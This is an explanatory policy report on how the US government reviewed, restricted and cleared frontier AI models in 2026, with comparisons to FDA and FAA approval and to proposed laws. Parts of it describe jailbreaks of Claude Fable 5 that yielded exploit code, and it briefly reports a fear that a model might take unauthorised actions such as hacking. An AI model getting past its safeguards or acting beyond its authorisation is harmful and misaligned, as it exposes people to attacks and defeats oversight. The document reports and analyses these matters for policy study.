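Officials considered compulsory review. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that an earlier draft would have required companies to give the government early access to new models, and that some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. The early-access rule would not necessarily have let the government block a release. By 20 May the draft was voluntary, and it postponed the question of what to do if testers found a model dangerous.

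President Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a call that morning from David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March. Sacks passed on the industry's fear that voluntary review could become licensing and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

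The abandoned draft, which Trump rejected as a possible obstacle to American companies, proposed advisory testing. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full text, which provides for a "voluntary framework" and disclaims any licensing requirement in the same words as the order Trump later signed. Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*, also described the latest draft as voluntary. The Next Web, in *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, describes a mandatory 90-day review, but it may have confused the draft with the earlier proposals.

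Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026). The signed order gave the government access for up to 30 days, down from up to 90 in the earlier version. The section on frontier models otherwise had only minor wording changes, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* also found the two versions largely similar.

### What section 3 provides

Most of the order concerns the government's own defences against hackers. Section 3 covers the review of models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

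The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this gives the final say to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The benchmark covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model qualify.

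Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. The government's access could begin on 2 August, 60 days before the public launch. The order sets no minimum for the government's access or for the gap between the two releases, so the developer could offer the government a week of access and launch publicly soon after the banks received the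 model.

Clause 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Sacks welcomed the signed order and wrote that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). That overstates the clause, which only prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for one. Section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. It also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue on the basis of clause 3(c) alone.

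The White House met the August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It had still not published them by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described even the range of models covered as unclear.

### Proof, deadlines, consequences and expertise

As in earlier advisory testing, neither the developer nor the government has to prove anything before release, and a developer that stays out of the framework loses nothing under the order. If the testers have not finished after 30 days, the developer can still release the model, as it could have on the first day.

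The order sets no penalty for a bad finding. Designation as a covered frontier model only makes a model eligible for the next stage of voluntary cooperation, and the order has no provision for a model that officials think even trusted partners should not have. Publicity is unlikely to make up for this, because the benchmark is classified and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". In the economic example of a developer with a costly flaw, advisory testing led to a repair only when the testers published the finding.

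The order is stronger on expertise, because the NSA employs some of the government's best hackers. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said earlier reviews had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. The official said the government now felt ready to examine a model alone.

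It is less certain whether CAISI has enough people. It had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024, according to a think tank cited in Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein write that companies released six models in a recent three-month period. At that rate, testers would have about six models to examine at any time if each review took 90 days. Reviews of 30 days would reduce that to about two but leave less time for each model. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the order relies on existing funds and leaves it unclear who should do some of the technical work.

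### Whether a president could require testing

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, argued on 5 May that existing law probably does not let a president make this kind of vetting compulsory. The most plausible basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry to meet national defence needs. President Biden had relied on it for his 2023 order on AI.

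Ball and Frazier reviewed the Act's main powers and concluded that forcing a developer to hand over a model did not fit any of them. Title I lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and give them priority. Title III lets the president support the production of critical goods with loans and grants. Neither has much to do with inspecting a commercial AI model. Title VII lets the government gather information from companies, including by inspecting their records, but the government usually uses it to find weaknesses in supply chains the country would need in a war.

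They dismissed two other laws more quickly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act deals with foreign threats, and the Communications Act of 1934 with broadcasting and telecommunications. Courts would probably not accept stretching either law to cover the review of American companies' models.

Their analysis was preliminary because the administration had not explained its view of the law. It also concerned a general duty to submit models. The government might still have legal means of stopping a particular model, such as the Anthropic model whose suspension it later required. But if Ball and Frazier are right, an executive order could not have created the system that Hassett described. Congress gave the FDA its power to refuse drugs, and a similar power over AI models would also have to come from Congress.

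They proposed instead that developers voluntarily give CAISI a model two or three weeks before launch. If CAISI found a serious threat, it would warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. If CISA's director judged that a significant incident was imminent, the agency could use an emergency fund to help local governments, companies and others find and fix weaknesses. Developers would have a reason to take part, because they would not want to be blamed for attacks that used a model they had withheld from testing.

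This kind of review could reduce harm without changing the model, because defenders would use the time to prepare. The benefit depends on how much they can repair in a few weeks. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since Trump's second term began, according to Mitchell, so it might have struggled to help many defenders at once.

### Too weak, or a brake on innovation

CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubted that the order would change how developers dealt with the government. Five leading companies had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part. Days before the cancelled ceremony, the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president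 to make testing mandatory.

Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, made a different criticism of the plan, which would also apply if testing were compulsory. The FDA is a civilian regulator whose rules are open to public comment and whose decisions companies can challenge in court. The NSA works in secret and exists to protect the United States, so it may learn what a model can do without telling the people who will use it. Secrecy is easier to justify for a test of hacking ability than for a drug trial, because publishing details could help attackers, but it still leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the testing is any good.

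Opponents of review worried mostly about delay. Daniel Castro, of a think tank funded partly by AI companies, told Politico that it would be "a huge issue" if the government could withhold approval, because a company that waited weeks or months longer than a competitor could lose heavily. This is a reasonable objection to licensing, but it applies much less to an order that lets a company decline review. A developer could also let the government test a model while finishing its own checks, which might avoid delaying the launch.

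Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged that a company that takes part in a long voluntary review may launch later than a competitor that does not. They thought even the 90-day version was worth the delay. Without a settled procedure, they argued, the government would improvise after a serious attack and probably go too far.

The Cato Institute (2026) objected that officials could use an approval system to punish companies they disliked. The administration's treatment of Anthropic supports this concern. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous lethal attacks and mass surveillance. The designation barred Anthropic's model from use on the department's contracts. Hegseth did this without a licensing law, so leaving licensing out of the June order did not remove the danger.

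## June to December 2026: how the US government held back models without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order stating that it did not create a licensing requirement for new AI models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to its two newest models. Two weeks later, officials were individually approving the first customers for OpenAI's latest model.

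### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong protections against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. The company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these protections in the month before launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). US and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the release. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

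Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

After the government learned of Amazon's report, it sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who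 worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone.

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so this was a recall. It took effect quickly because customers used the model over the internet and had no copies of its weights.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that it had refused. A senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, it said that the government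 had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That last claim has some support, because by the end of 2025 UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

Anthropic later gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, turning off Fable 5 did little to stop anyone from doing what Amazon's researchers had done. Officials may have worried more about what a better jailbreak could unlock. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* points out that Fable 5 was built on Mythos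 5, so a way past its safeguards raised fears about the underlying model's hacking abilities.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

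Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens conversations. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for their research.

If Sacks's account is accurate, the case is unusually direct evidence of what a power to block can do. Officials asked Anthropic to repair a flaw, and it declined. After they cut off its sales, it made the repair within three weeks. But Anthropic disputes how serious the flaw was, and might have fixed it later anyway, as it had fixed others that government testers reported. The repair was also to a filter around the model, much like the changes that followed advisory testing in 2025. HSF Kramer found that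 Anthropic had made another change, which had little to do with safety. It had updated its privacy policy so that it could collect users' nationality, presumably to comply with the directive.

The repair may not have been the only reason the government relented. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked it to lift the restrictions, and critics warned that foreign competitors would gain ground while a leading American model was unavailable.

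### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to stop semiconductor sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

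The letter cited two legal grounds (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

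Lawyers mainly doubted that using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power. The letter also covered foreign nationals from every country, while the regulation concerned particular countries.

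The department could reply that access may give away part of the technology, because a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on large numbers of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

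Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer might contain instructions for a cyberattack. That argument supports controlling dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block such answers, which was in dispute. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the findings of the government's own testers gave the order little obvious support, although strong safeguards might still be inadequate for a very dangerous model.

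Members of Congress questioned the legal basis for the controls in a letter to the Commerce Department on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and the department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. The department therefore got what it wanted without first having to defend its reading of the law in court.

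Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had to approve the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications. When asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). The 2 June order described its review as voluntary, but after this testimony a developer could reasonably expect trouble if it declined.

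### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch. It knew it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request to limit the release came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026).

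Two days later OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave officials the names of proposed customers and received feedback from them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, as a preview for partners whose participation the company had shared with the government. OpenAI objected to making this the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks.

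CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Mitchell reported that the administration cleared the model. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This may be the clearest public sign that American officials influenced a frontier model before its general release. But it is unclear from the remark whether OpenAI changed the model, its filters or only its launch plans. It is also unclear how much the government delayed the release. At the limited launch, OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the general release, so the government may have added little delay. Alternatively, OpenAI may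 have scheduled those tests to make use of a delay it already faced.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and no public order required it. But the company agreed while the Commerce Department was still keeping its main rival's best public model off the market, so refusing would have been a considerable risk.

### The unpublished framework

Both companies expected the June order to produce a more predictable procedure. Officials finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin reported that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Large AI companies had read it, but most open-source developers, who publish their models for others to run, had not, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Open-source developers arguably need advance notice most, because they cannot withdraw a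 model after release.

The campaign group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies to obtain the framework, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Within two weeks the government handed over 132 pages, with nearly all the text blacked out. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the pages revealed little except that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. The two sides then reached an agreement over the records, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

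Some secrecy about the hacking test is reasonable, because developers could prepare for its questions if they were published. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who may use a restricted model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the lack of public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the hacking standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, check the standard.

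CAISI also became less open. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a news report, based on several unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of leading models' abilities. In November the Associated Press confirmed that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and found that it had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials, who work for the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

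A reviewer that can threaten to stop a release relies less on publicity to get a flaw fixed. But a developer that does not know the standard cannot design for it, and may not learn of a problem until the model is finished. Boeing and the FAA agree on what counts as proof years before an aircraft is ready. The companies that have read the framework may have a similar advantage over those that have not.

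### The report of further refusals

In the Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down.

VandeHei did not name the models or their developers, or say when officials acted, on what grounds or under what authority. He cited no document or official. "Several" could include Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which might leave only one or two others. "Rejected" could mean a formal order, a request that the developer chose to follow, or an unfavourable assessment after which the developer dropped the release.

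The voluntary review in the June order could not have given officials the authority to hold back models. They could have sent more "is informed" letters. These letters are confidential, and the public learned of the first one because Anthropic announced it, so if a company stayed silent, the public might not learn of a refusal. Officials could also have asked companies to hold back models, as they did with OpenAI.

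The administration tried to influence research as well as releases. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Officials asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies paused. The nearest equivalent in drug law is a clinical hold, but that is a legal order, and the FDA tells the company what it must correct.

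### Contracts, the Pentagon's label and the accord

The government can also press developers as a large customer. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August AI companies were proposing safety measures to the White House partly to protect their federal contracts. But the government can use contracts for purposes other than safety. HSF Kramer describes proposed terms that would let agencies use the AI they buy however they choose, even if its developer would prefer limits.

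The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because of such a dispute. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that Anthropic was the first American company to receive this label. Anthropic lost government business and went to court, but the label did not stop it from selling models to the public.

The dispute also makes the Fable 5 order harder to interpret. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Both suggest that hostility towards Anthropic partly motivated the order. But the administration soon held back a model from OpenAI, though it had no comparable dispute with that company, and it lifted the restrictions on Anthropic in less than three weeks. A real security concern probably prompted the order, though officials may have treated Anthropic more harshly because of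 the earlier dispute.

On 29 September AI companies made further commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed with President Trump. The accord itself does not make it illegal to break these commitments, but after the events of June a company might still hesitate to do so.

### Delays that the companies chose

Some developers chose to delay their models. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its newest model by six weeks and limiting employees' use of it. Anthropic had found that its filters against misuse were not good enough for a model this capable. It also feared that the model might take unauthorised actions, such as hacking. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for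 latest frontier model to address security*).

Six weeks is longer than the government's restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 combined. A developer can therefore accept a costly delay without a public order, at least for a time. Amodei also made clear that Anthropic would not let competitors overtake it, and he hoped the pause would encourage them to support a wider pause. This fits the economic argument that a delay costs a company less if its rivals have to wait too.

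The announcement is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do without government pressure. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market over an alleged weakness in their safeguards, so the company had reason to fear a repeat. Anthropic had shown caution before that, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April. But if officials sometimes slow unreleased models in private, outsiders cannot always tell whether a company chose a delay or officials requested it.

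### Compared with a refusal by the FDA or FAA

| | FDA | FAA | US restrictions on AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Yes, in law and regulations | Yes, with special conditions for new features | No |
| Written reasons for the developer | Yes, in a letter listing the deficiencies | Yes, as in its 2021 letter on the 777X | None in Anthropic's letter |
| Appeal | Federal court | Federal court | No published procedure, though a customer sued |
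| Equal treatment | The same law covers all drug companies | The same rules cover all manufacturers, with some exemptions | Case by case |

The older regulators do not always meet these standards. The FDA kept most of its refusal letters from the public until 2025, and Congress excused Boeing from a rule on cockpit alerts. But the FDA did explain its refusals to the companies. In 1960, Frances Kelsey told Merrell in a letter which studies were missing from its application for thalidomide. Anthropic, by contrast, had to work out the government's objections from conversations.

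The arrangement with OpenAI is more like the FAA's private agreement on the DC-10's cargo door in 1972, when officials also relied on a company's cooperation instead of a public order. That informality let the manufacturer avoid a compulsory repair in 1972, and in 2026 it let the government get a restriction that it might not have been able to defend in court. In both cases, outsiders could not check whether the terms were adequate.

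Critics worried most about favouritism. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on the government's power. A company that officials dislike could wait longer than a competitor with an equally dangerous model, and without a published standard it would have trouble proving that it was treated unfairly.

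The Commerce Department could reduce this problem under its existing powers. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish the technical features that bring a model under export controls, so that every developer would know the threshold. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first measure if, as Anthropic found, weaker models could do the same work. Such a scale could give officials and developers specific criteria to debate, but if the government adopted it unchanged, companies would be setting the test for their own models.

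The informal approach has the advantage of speed. The government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release and cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks of its limited launch. When the FDA rejects a new drug and later approves it, the wait is typically more than a year. A slow procedure would be a serious problem for AI models, which competitors may match within weeks. Kessler told Congress that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. But publishing criteria and giving written reasons need not take long. Anthropic itself argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in statute.

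## 2017 to 2026: laws and proposals that would let a government refuse an AI release

Scholars began proposing a legal power to refuse AI releases nine years before Anthropic asked Congress to create one. By December 2026 China required registration before a public launch, the European Union could order a model off the market, and the United States had several bills but no law.

### The idea before 2026

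In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that courts would cope badly with complex algorithms because it is hard to predict how the algorithms will behave or to trace the harm they cause. Drugs pose similar problems. Tutt proposed a federal agency that could classify algorithms by their complexity and potential for harm, keep some off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and effective, and restrict how people used them. He also described milder versions of the agency that would only write standards or require disclosure, and he proposed requiring approval before release only for the most opaque and dangerous algorithms.

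Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, was more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell listed several ways in which frontier models fit drug-style approval poorly. The product is hard to define, since one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into an app. Some possible harms are so uncertain that nobody can estimate their probability. A danger may also spread from one system to others. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, but thought governments should first learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests.

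The AI Now Institute also doubted that approval suited general-purpose models, but it valued the FDA's power partly for the information it makes companies produce. The thousands of unsupported claims that drug companies made before 1962 are good evidence for this view.

*Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal based on the FAA's process, had the most detailed design. It would cover only the largest AI projects and require approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. The difficulties it lists include developers who release a model without permission, unreliable tests, and the cost of reviewing models that turn out to be harmless. The regulator would know least at the first approval, because the model would not exist yet, and would have to judge the developer's plans and its record with smaller models. But only an approval at that stage could prevent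 harm that a model causes inside the company.

### What existing law allows

China comes closest to requiring permission. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The rules call this a filing, but in practice officials test the model and the company waits for registration before launching. Under a national standard, companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and their models must meet set pass marks, such as declining at least 95% of a sample of questions they should refuse.

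A government can write a numerical standard for a general-purpose model if it chooses a narrow enough set of harms, as China has. Its test largely concerns political and other forbidden content, which is easier to check than whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The country's rules also exempt models that a company uses without offering them to the public in China.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require approval before launch. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, test a model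 itself and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American states rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law treats as large. The state cannot stop a release. New York's legislature went further in 2025 and passed the RAISE Act, a bill that would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The remaining duties are similar to California's and take effect on 1 January 2027.

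### Two company plans

In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a federal law, and Anthropic (2026) published its own about a week later. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* from the Institute for Security and Technology, reproduces OpenAI's plan in full with a critical commentary. Both companies wanted to replace voluntary testing with legal duties, but they disagreed about whether the government should be able to block a model's release.

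| Provision | OpenAI's plan | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most capable, with no threshold given | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year |
| Dangers covered | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; AI that speeds up its own development | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research |
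| Who tests | CAISI, before public release | The developer, with a regular review by an independent evaluator |
| After a bad finding | CAISI recommends changes and the developer decides | An agency can seek fines, a ban on further models or limits on existing ones |
| If the review is late | The developer may release without penalty | Failure to complete a required evaluation is a violation |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Civil penalties that rise with global revenue and repeated violations |
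| State laws on the same risks | Federal law replaces them | They stay unless the federal law is at least as strong |

OpenAI would make the test compulsory but leave its findings advisory. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, which is an advance on the secret assessments of 2026. In the economic example of a developer with a costly flaw, publication was enough to get the developer to make cheap repairs. Khan thinks disclosure and liability would work for most risks but not for a catastrophe, because a lawsuit afterwards cannot undo it.

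The rule on missed deadlines in OpenAI's plan resembles the automatic clearance in the 1938 drug law, except that the FDA could prevent clearance by objecting and CAISI could not. Since the plan would let the developer release a model even after a bad report, a missed deadline would mainly mean that customers and officials lacked the report at launch. This would happen most often when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of immediate clearance, or enough funding for CAISI to meet its deadlines. A House draft bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan considers the tests fairly cheap to run, but CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for a small number of experts.

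Anthropic's plan has more force, though its details are weaker than the phrase "block or deter" suggests. It describes four violations that would let an agency act:

- The developer has not completed and published the required evaluations and reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards.

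The plan requires developers to engage evaluators "regularly" and to publish risk reports at least every six months, but it does not require a favourable review before each launch. Suppose a developer publishes its own reports and launches a model in March, and an independent evaluator concludes in May that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The agency could then seek to restrict the model and stop the developer from releasing others, but the model would already have been on sale for two months. If the developer had published the model's weights, a restriction would come too late.

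Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described something closer to certification in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published alongside the plan. He wrote that the government should model AI regulation on the FAA, and that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if it failed to meet high safety standards. The company offered lawmakers several ways to do this and suggested they could begin with a lighter version.

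Amodei explained that Anthropic had supported only transparency laws until then because the dangers had been too vague in 2023 and 2024 to write good rules about, but that Mythos Preview's hacking ability had made one of them concrete. In the same essay, he argued that drug regulators should prepare to approve AI-designed medicines faster. He feared that drug review would delay AI's medical benefits and that too little review of AI itself would let its risks grow.

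Anthropic's plan depends heavily on the evaluators, who would get unredacted reports, access to the developer's most capable models and the freedom to publish their concerns. Because developers might shop for lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. An episode in November showed the limits of publication. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assessed Anthropic's AI development and reported that the company had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026). The public learned that Anthropic had withheld evidence but could not judge that evidence.

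Khan questions whether the United States needs private assessors. Governments use them when there are too many products for officials to examine, as with cloud computing services. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the work, and the government would not first have to create and license a new profession.

### From release to development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he outlined a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on using AI to build its successors, and control over the pace of progress.

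The June plan mostly concerned deployment. In November Amodei proposed letting the government also block the training of a frontier model, or its use inside the company, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The embedded evaluators would have much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has already begun working with some voluntarily. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to help build the next one.

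This would move AI regulation closer to drug law, under which the FDA can stop human trials long before a company applies to sell a drug. But drug law specifies fairly precisely what evidence companies need. Reason points out that Amodei did not define "unacceptable risk", although he asked for a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

OpenAI's position also changed. On the same day, its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become, with developers proving that their safeguards work before they cross the next threshold. In June, OpenAI had wanted developers to keep the final decision on release. The new proposal would put the burden of proof on developers, but it would create a power to block releases only if someone other than the developer judged the proof.

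### The bills in Congress

VandeHei and Allen reported that none of these appeals had led to a new law by 2 December. Members of Congress had proposed a wide range of powers, but most of the bills would have given agencies much less than the power to refuse a release.

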